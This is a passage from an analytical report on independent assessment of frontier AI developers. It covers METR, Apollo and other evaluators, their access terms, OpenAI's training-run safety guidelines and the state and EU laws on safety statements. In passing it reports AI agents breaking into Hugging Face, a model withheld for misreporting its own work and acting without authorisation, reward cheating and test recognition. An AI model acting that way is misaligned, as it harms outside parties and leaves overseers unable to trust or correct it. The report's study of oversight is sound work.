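Assurances also need updating. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received updated answers to an earlier questionnaire, a version of the model that OpenAI called "railfree", and access to the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post before publication. METR disclosed both conditions at the top of the post.

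### Working inside the company

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer, with access to some of its internal systems and staff. Embedded assessors can look up facts that other reviewers have to ask for, but the developer still limits their time, their access and what they may publish.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI's offices, but they had little time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI at first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Ryan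 Greenblatt, the critic of safety cases and one of the three investigators, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the investigators themselves reported the main limitation described here.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, tried a closer arrangement at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They worked on company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site.

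OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive information. CNA reports that METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI later told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards. The reviewers had not verified the fixes. They assessed the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, but OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. Their findings therefore describe the old system, and readers have only OpenAI's statement about the state of the new one.

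Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the start that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers therefore have METR's word that they have seen most of what mattered, even though they don't know what the companies removed. By contrast, if a subject is missing from the summary of the OpenAI pilot, readers cannot tell whether the researchers found nothing or OpenAI took it out. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

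### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. Later that week, Anthropic announced that it had started giving six METR employees access similar to what its own risk assessment staff have.

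Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a form of controlled disclosure, in which outsiders study information that the company will not publish and then report their evidence and conclusions.

The six METR researchers have company laptops and office space at Anthropic. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may publicly question those redactions as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

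Accounts of the agreement differ on what METR can see. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, privileged information and certain architecture details among the things Anthropic may redact. The difference matters because METR sees redacted information and can take it into account in its conclusions. A model's architecture may affect how much of its reasoning appears as readable text, so METR needs a formal assurance from Anthropic on that point if it cannot see the architecture.

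Anthropic is developing three tiers for evaluators, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can challenge.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier, so Anthropic can block publication of its review. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The public has particular reason to want this review, because Anthropic had just admitted an eleven-month gap in its filters on that subject. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. This could encourage SecureBio to be cautious in its criticism, even if neither side intends it.

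Anthropic compares the METR arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of experience with the process. He thinks six people will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and will inevitably leave some areas unexamined. Another weakness of the comparison is that bank examiners have legal powers, while Anthropic could end METR's access.

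Krell's objection is serious, but it applies mainly to broad conclusions. Six people cannot check everything at Anthropic, though they could trace a few important claims back to the original records. Their report will be easier to interpret if it lists the areas they did not examine. METR has promised to describe the limits of its scope and access.

METR's separate investigation of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, which ended in October, tested how far such openness can help. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In a statement that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR says it was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. It also provided a table of the important evidence, marking what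 it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and METR concluded that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

The evidence was ambiguous, and readers who can't see it can't tell whether they would have interpreted it as METR did. This was a problem even though nobody had accused METR of bias or poor work. Another reviewer with the same access could help, as a second set of graders would for Model M.

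### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, which it also presented as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement among AI companies. Their work is narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

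| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Covers one training run; a broader study of monitoring still needs agreement |
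| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training by analysing the inner workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may receive source code, training data, technical documents and intermediate versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. This is much more access than DeepMind's reviewers had. OpenAI says the first assessments will complement its safety cases, and Apollo's task resembles a safety case. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted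 it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it.

The third claim, about internal use, is partly a factual claim about past events. To check it, Apollo needs complete logs and has to know which incidents OpenAI's monitors missed. OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, even when that information is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

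Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for two weeks because it raised too many false alarms. If Apollo had access to the monitor's logs, it could look for the gap and publish what it found. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm her account. If OpenAI declined to confirm or correct it, Apollo could report that it had asked for a formal statement about monitoring and had not received one, but it could not publish what the engineer had said.

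Such a rule is reasonable because staff can be mistaken about what happened on another team, and a company should not have to answer for every casual remark. A formal attestation also turns a remark into a statement that the company must stand behind. Auditors similarly ask managers to confirm important oral statements in writing.

But the rule gives OpenAI early notice of what Apollo has heard. If only four people knew about the monitor, OpenAI could infer from the request for confirmation who had talked. Refusals are also hard for readers to interpret. OpenAI might decline because the story is true and embarrassing, because it involves a trade secret, or because nobody has had time to check it. Apollo could help by publishing how many attestations it requested and received, and the reason OpenAI gave for each refusal.

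### Approved interviews and no internal chat

Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

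The Model M example shows why chat matters. According to the official record, the team improving the prompts and tools reached a score of 16. But someone might have posted in a chat channel about reaching 26 over a weekend with a method the team never tried again. An assessor who read only the report would have no reason to ask about it. The head of testing, whom the company would approve for an interview, might not know about it either.

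Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who criticised Anthropic's staff survey, complains more broadly that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He still welcomes the agreements as credible work that OpenAI commissioned voluntarily. He also quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who called the METR agreement "extremely narrow" but considers the collaborations a reasonable first step. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment.

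OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. According to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, the company also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list and can ask it for statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, described the access as deep and said it covers the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims.

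Limits on access also protect legitimate interests. AI companies worry that evaluators might carry secrets to competitors, and METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Internal chat also contains private conversations and commercial plans unrelated to safety. OpenAI could deal with much of this by letting assessors use company devices to search the channels of the teams they are assessing, as METR and Redwood did to search its code.

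The narrow scope is easier to defend, because a thorough study of one training run may be more useful than a superficial survey of the whole company. Reviewers must then limit their conclusions to what they studied. If METR finds nothing alarming in OpenAI's largest run, that is little evidence about smaller runs, and no evidence about whether the company follows its own rules.

Letting OpenAI approve the interviewees is harder to justify, because the people best placed to reveal an unknown problem are often those nobody thought to list. The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal models is also harder to justify. Outsiders can test released models themselves, but they depend almost entirely on assessors for information about internal ones.

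### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside evaluators.

Mowshowitz reports that the dismissals were ostensibly for inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety, and he leaves open whether they were justified. An employer can have good reasons to punish such a breach. Companies give outside evaluators access only because they trust everyone involved to respect its limits, and an employee who ignores those limits could make the company less willing to admit evaluators in future.

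The researchers argue that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's public promise to give outside auditors employee-like access. Mikita Balesni says that in the week he left, he saw auditors negotiating over small improvements in their access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. After the November announcement, Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. All three say the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. They know the company's dealings with evaluators at first hand, but they also have a personal dispute with it.

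Outsiders don't have the facts to decide whether the dismissals were fair. Fair or not, the dismissals may discourage other staff from talking to Apollo, because an employee who is unsure what counts as helping an assessor and what counts as leaking is safest saying little. Mowshowitz warns of such a chilling effect, though there is no direct evidence yet that staff have become less candid.

Even a modest loss of candour could greatly reduce what an assessor learns from interviews. Suppose five engineers each know about the same serious fault, and each independently has a 50% chance of mentioning it. The chance that none of them does is about 3%, so an assessor who hears nothing has good reason to think there is no fault. If fear reduces each engineer's chance of speaking to 10%, the chance that nobody mentions the fault rises to 59%, and an assessor who hears nothing learns very little.

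METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. This would help only if employees knew in advance what they were free to say. A developer could give staff written permission to tell named assessors anything relevant to the assessment, while keeping its restrictions on what the assessors may publish. It could also agree to tell the assessors whenever it disciplines someone they have interviewed. With both measures in place, the developer could still dismiss an employee who gave secrets to a competitor.

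### Who chooses and who pays

Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial criteria. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that the organization accepts no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them.

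METR is less independent operationally, because its work depends on access that developers can withdraw. It has still published criticism of Anthropic several times and kept its access, and a developer that excluded METR after a bad report would attract attention. But outsiders cannot see which criticisms an evaluator softened or which questions it chose not to ask.

Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work. Contract work need not make Goodfire's research worse, and refusing the offer suggests that the company values its independence. But if a team helps OpenAI debug training and later reports on the result, it is partly assessing its own work. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is due to evaluate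 Anthropic's models, and Accenture has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since 2025.

Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators. If qualified groups differ in how strict they are, a company can benefit by picking one it finds easy to work with, even if everyone in that group is honest. The public would learn more if developers disclosed which evaluators they had considered and which had declined because of the terms.

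The Nimrod disaster shows why independence should not be judged only by who pays the reviewer. The Ministry of Defence's project team hired QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as its independent adviser on the safety case, so QinetiQ was not working for BAE Systems, the manufacturer it was checking. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that QinetiQ nevertheless supported BAE's work without having read the company's reports. QinetiQ also sent a poorly briefed representative to the meeting where the project team was to accept the safety case, and he did not ask the questions that would have exposed the gaps in it.

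QinetiQ's independence from the manufacturer was of little use because its customer wanted the project finished and nobody had made clear what QinetiQ had to check. QinetiQ's endorsement may have done harm by giving others a reason not to look for themselves. An AI evaluator that takes no money from a developer could fail in the same way, for example by letting the developer list it as a reviewer of a safety case when it had read only a summary. An outside endorsement should therefore state which documents the reviewers read and which claims they tested.

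Credit rating agencies, which estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, had a more familiar conflict of interest. Since the 1970s, the large agencies have mostly charged the issuers of the debt rather than the investors who rely on the ratings. Before 2008, banks combined thousands of mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate them. A bank that disliked one agency's likely rating could go to another. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report.

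The agencies also relied on the banks for information about the underlying loans. Examiners from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US financial regulator, noted in 2008 that the agencies had no duty to verify it. An agency could apply its model correctly and still produce a worthless rating if borrowers had lied about their incomes.

Issuers also paid the rating agencies to rate ordinary corporate bonds, and the agencies did much better there, so payment by issuers cannot fully explain their failures on mortgage securities. Mortgage securities were new and complicated, with a short record of defaults, and a few large banks provided much of the business. AI assessment is more like this market than the one for corporate bonds, because it has only a handful of possible clients, the product is new, and there is almost no record for checking an evaluator's opinions.

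### Licensed verifiers and pooled funding

Some researchers want to replace these voluntary arrangements with a licensed profession. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. The government would set the outcomes, such as a maximum level of some risk, and the regulators would compete to find good ways of achieving them. Regulators that failed to do so would lose their licences.

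The main attraction of licensed private regulators is expertise. Governments find it hard to hire people who understand frontier AI, and detailed rules go out of date quickly. Private regulators could pay more and change their methods faster. Licensing could also give assessors a legal right to see what they need, so they would no longer have to negotiate access with the companies they assess.

Critics reply that companies would choose the most lenient regulator, as banks could with rating agencies. Competition can make this worse. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn's *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011) found that when the agency Fitch took business from its two larger rivals, the rivals' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well. Hadfield and Clark would rely on the government to withdraw the licences of lenient regulators. But the government would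 need expertise to recognise bad work, and their proposal assumes that such expertise is scarce.

How governments reward private regulators also matters. Paolo Bova and colleagues modelled the proposal using game theory in *Both eyes open* (2023). They found that paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour could fail, because companies would adapt to how hard the regulators were looking and regulators would have less reason to improve their methods. They recommend paying regulators by default and withholding payment when they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. This requires someone to discover the misses, which is difficult if the harm is rare.

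Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the auditing organisation AVERI in January 2026. It has concentrated on standards for audits. According to MINT Research, AVERI's framework has 47 co-authors and defines four levels of assurance for frontier AI audits. A common scale could help readers compare reviews, especially if each level specified how much the auditors had verified and how much they had taken on trust. A developer could still choose a low level unless customers or regulators demanded a higher one.

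Pooled funding would deal with payment more directly, because developers would pay into a common fund and an independent body would choose and pay the assessors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested a similar idea with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the auditors' measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

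This is unusually good evidence that changing who selects and pays auditors can make them more honest. But the researchers introduced several changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much pooled payment alone would achieve. Repeat measurements probably mattered too, and they are easier for a chimney than for an AI model. A second team can measure the same chimney's emissions within days, but two teams assessing whether a model hides its abilities might reasonably disagree.

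Random assignment also needs many competent auditors. Gujarat had them, but only a few organisations can assess a frontier model, and they specialise in different things. A random draw might send a biosecurity group to examine a training run, so the body in charge of the fund would have to match assessors to tasks. That would give it considerable power, and the companies would lobby over who ran it.

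The United States considered a similar reform for credit ratings. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to rate new mortgage securities and similar products. Opponents argued that agencies would have less reason to do good work if they received assignments regardless, and that investors might think the government had approved the ratings. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it.

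The objection about incentives is weaker for AI, because developers currently have little reason to choose the evaluator that is best at finding problems. A fund could also keep some competition by giving more work to evaluators whose findings others had replicated. But funding would not give an assessor access to OpenAI's chat system or protect an engineer who spoke to the assessor. Assessors would also need rights of access and publication that the developer could not negotiate away.

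## Who signs, and what the law requires

Only a law can give assessors rights that a developer cannot negotiate away. Laws in Europe and several American states now cover what developers say about the risks of their models. These laws mostly put the duty on the company as a whole, so somebody inside it still has to decide whether a safety statement is good enough to issue. In September 2026, OpenAI published a detailed account of how it thinks people should make that decision before a training run.

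### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning and began rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 28 September it published guidelines for such runs in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes these steps:

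1. The company completes a safety case before the run starts or continues.
2. A colleague writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the safety case and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the safety case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run.
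4. The senior leader in charge of the run answers directly for the safety case and for the response to any incident. Safety also counts in performance reviews.
5. Internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, can read the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
6. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, the company immediately starts a plan to pause every affected run.

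OpenAI's wording is more cautious than this list suggests. It wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a run continues, and that "ideally" it would amount to a safety case. It treats full safety cases as "an aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. Bu's headline says executives have a veto, but the article reports that OpenAI was still putting the recommendations into practice.

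The safety case should cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it. For training, people and AI agents check the data and tasks for flaws that would let a model earn rewards by cheating. For containment, the company attacks its own sandboxes (the closed environments in which models run) to find weaknesses, and keeps records of its agents' actions that nobody can alter. For monitoring, an urgent alert automatically pauses the run if nobody acknowledges it in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set levels of test recognition that block further progress.

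An auditor can check many of these items directly, for example by looking in the logs to see whether an alert went unanswered and whether the run then stopped. But a run could satisfy every item and still produce a model with dangerous aims, so someone has to argue that the items together make the risk acceptable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the full list would be "miles ahead" of current practice, but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about the habit of listing known risks one by one. He also wants OpenAI to record an incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it.

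### Dissent in writing

The dissent report is a small version of the counter-case that safety engineers use. For Model M, the colleague might raise the possibility of repeated attempts within the $500 limit. The team would then have to test this or explain why it doesn't matter. The people with vetoes could read the objection and the answer. Because someone has to write the report, criticism becomes part of a colleague's job rather than a sign of disloyalty.

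Two OpenAI employees raised a similar objection without any such procedure, according to a New York Times report that DT Next carried as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, they warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say no extra security followed. OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

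The two employees got an answer, but it was about the schedule, not the danger. A duty to respond would therefore have changed little by itself. Such a duty helps only if someone who can stop the work must also judge whether the response meets the objection.

A dissenter also needs time, because someone with two days to read a long safety case will mostly find the faults that are easy to see. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its models, has left the company. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes him as saying that, as OpenAI goes from one launch to the next, "it is failing to achieve the level of care" he thinks necessary.

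OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026 makes it harder to know how freely staff will write. One of the three, Jasmine Wang, had co-led the company's safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that staff could no longer distinguish normal work from grounds for dismissal. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

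OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Korbak says the company told him the breach was his contact with a third party through "unsanctioned channels", in a Wall Street Journal account carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The three say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

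A dissent report stays inside the company, so writing one should not expose anybody to the same accusation. But employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs over unclear rules may soften their dissent, and a veto holder who read the softened version would think the safety case was sound. OpenAI could guard against this by promising in writing that nothing in a dissent report will count against its author.

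### Three people who can say no

A veto is stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's power to recommend, because it would let the head of safety stop a training run that everyone else wanted to continue. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier version of the framework, proposed giving several groups a veto and cited the Challenger launch, which the shuttle's engineers could advise against but not prevent. The commentary also warned that a company could easily ignore such a rule if it were not committed to it.

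The benefit of giving several reviewers a veto depends on how independent they are. Suppose each reviewer approves 95% of the runs that are safe enough and 60% of those that are not, like the experts in the earlier example. Three independent reviewers would let through about 22% of the unsafe runs, compared with 60% for one reviewer, but they would also stop 14% of the safe runs instead of 5%. If all three rely on the same flawed safety case, they will let through much closer to 60% of the unsafe runs.

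OpenAI's three veto holders would have different jobs, but two of them lead research, and the third may not be independent of it either. aidatumpoint reports in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* that OpenAI merged its safety and research teams in 2026 under a vice-president who reports to the chief research officer. This newsletter is a weak source, but OpenAI could easily settle the matter by publishing who appoints each veto holder and who can remove them.

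A veto can also affect who gets the job, because a company may prefer a head of safety who seems unlikely to halt an expensive run. A sceptic who can only argue might then prevent more harm than a veto holder who never sees a problem. Fixed terms would help if the company could not cut them short. OpenAI told Obsolete in 2025 that the leadership of its Safety Advisory Group rotates every year (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*), but it gave continuity and fresh perspectives as its reasons, not independence. Mowshowitz would give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well, so that they do not all sit at one level of management.

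Personal accountability has a similar weakness. The senior leader in charge of a run has reasons to finish it as well as to keep it safe. If nothing goes wrong, a performance review may reward that leader even if the safety case was weak and the company was just lucky. Reviewers would do better to grade the safety case as it stood on the day of approval, taking the dissent report into account.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so the vetoes do not extend to internal use or release. OpenAI can still hold back a finished model. In late September it dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said in a Wall Street Journal interview that this was because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to act without the user's authorisation. This explanation is more specific than most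 assurances of safety, and a named person gave it. But the reasons Mowshowitz quotes include no scores or passing mark, so readers can't tell how much worse a model has to be before OpenAI withholds it.

### What OpenAI reported in November

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had "introduced new processes such as safety cases" and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release. The company also said it had restructured its research systems to cut models off from the internet, and that it monitored all internal deployments in which models use tools.

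"Introduced" could mean one trial safety case or a completed one for every run. The approval language is also loose, since the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI could make its progress much clearer by stating how many runs had a finished safety case, how many of those had a dissent and a reply, and whether anyone had used a veto. The monitoring statement is better because "all" is a factual claim that an auditor with access to the logs could disprove.

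### Approval at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's policy gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in the version of September 2025, allows the company to release a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels only after an "appropriate governance function" finds the safety case adequate, but an outsider can't tell from that term who would sign.

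The companies differ more over outside review. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviews of the company's risk reports and conduct. OpenAI's guidelines give auditors access to safety cases, but a training run does not have to wait for their approval. None of the three companies gives an outsider a veto. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three of the earliest policies only expressed an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

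The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked it first in five of six areas. OpenAI came first in the sixth, risk assessment, for its broad tests and its work with external testers. The index came out in July, the same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A company can assess its models more thoroughly than its competitors and still fail to contain them, so a good grade for assessment does not replace having a named person check the safeguards.

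### What a statement must contain by law

The main laws and agreements make very different demands on a developer's safety statement:

| | Is a generalised assertion enough? | Who may check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No | The European Commission's AI Office, and outside evaluators unless an exemption applies | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
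| California's SB 53 | Sometimes | The state's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Sometimes | The state's attorney general and a new office in its financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | No legal test exists | Auditors and a board committee | None |

The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets the most demanding requirements. A developer that signs it must send the AI Office a report on each of its most capable models. In the report, the developer must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. The developer must also explain how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

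The bare assertion about Model M and the version with general reasons would both fail this test, because neither includes any indication of when it would stop being true. The detailed version is better because it has an expiry date and conditions for withdrawal, but it would still fall short because it gives reasons why the model lacks an ability and none why the remaining risk is acceptable.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how a company turns this duty into a procedure. OpenAI commits to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable and what could foreseeably undermine that conclusion, drawing on its Safety Advisory Group and, where appropriate, on outside experts. It treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. Experts still decide whether a model has reached a threshold, through "a holistic judgment based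 on the totality of available evidence", and the Code allows this as long as the company writes down its reasons.

The same company can therefore make two similar-sounding statements about different dangers. The governance framework follows California law and counts a risk as serious if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. The *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach, sets a much higher threshold, starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. An OpenAI expert who says that a model poses no risk of "severe harm" should say which document's definition applies.

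Signatories of the Code must normally also have qualified independent evaluators test a model. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, a comparison they make themselves. They are also exempt if they searched early and could not find anyone qualified, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty. This second exemption may apply often, because so few organisations can do the work.

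The Code has other limits. The detailed report goes to the AI Office, and the public sees a summary at most. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the Code appeared in 2025, although a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the AI Act. The Commission can fine these developers for breaking the Act rather than the Code, and only from August 2026. A month earlier, Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, came last in the Future of Life Institute's index. It is too early to tell whether the threat of fines will improve such results.

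A duty to keep reports current may matter as much as their contents. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* notes that OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and must revise them if further training or new connections to other software raise the risk. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance in Europe and OpenAI OpCo LLC in California, but the public cannot learn from either arrangement which expert made the judgement.

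### False and misleading statements

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, as TensorFeed notes. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The law does not set a level of safety that a model must reach, and a short summary could meet the summary requirement while leaving out most of what a reviewer would need.

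The statute's more important rule for attestations bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

This protects honest experts who are wrong, but it could reward vagueness. If the Model M statement says that graders accepted 11 of the 60 results and the true number was 31, the attorney general can prove it false. A claim worded as "in our expert judgement" is much harder to disprove, because the state would have to show that the experts did not hold that view or had no reasonable basis for it.

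The word "misleading" may close part of this gap. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a case about statements to investors, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. The court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By analogy, an AI company that gives its "expert judgement" about a model implies that its experts have looked into the question. Courts don't have to read SB 53 the same way, but a developer would be unwise to assume that giving an opinion without reasons carries no legal risk.

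SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they have reasonable cause to report a serious danger to the authorities, so a dissenter whom the veto holders have overruled can still report it. For a company that spends far more than the maximum fine on a single training run, publicity and the release of internal documents in a lawsuit are probably stronger deterrents.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and its final version closely follows California's law. Like that law, it lets the state act over missing reports and false statements but does not require a developer to prove that a model is safe. In both states, a developer can therefore make a general claim that its model is safe, provided it has filed the required documents and does not mislead anyone.

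### Laws about the auditors

Illinois takes a different approach in SB 315, which provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An audit makes a generalised assertion riskier because the developer will have to show an outsider the basis for it. The added risk depends on whether auditors examine the developer's reasoning or only check that it followed its own framework.

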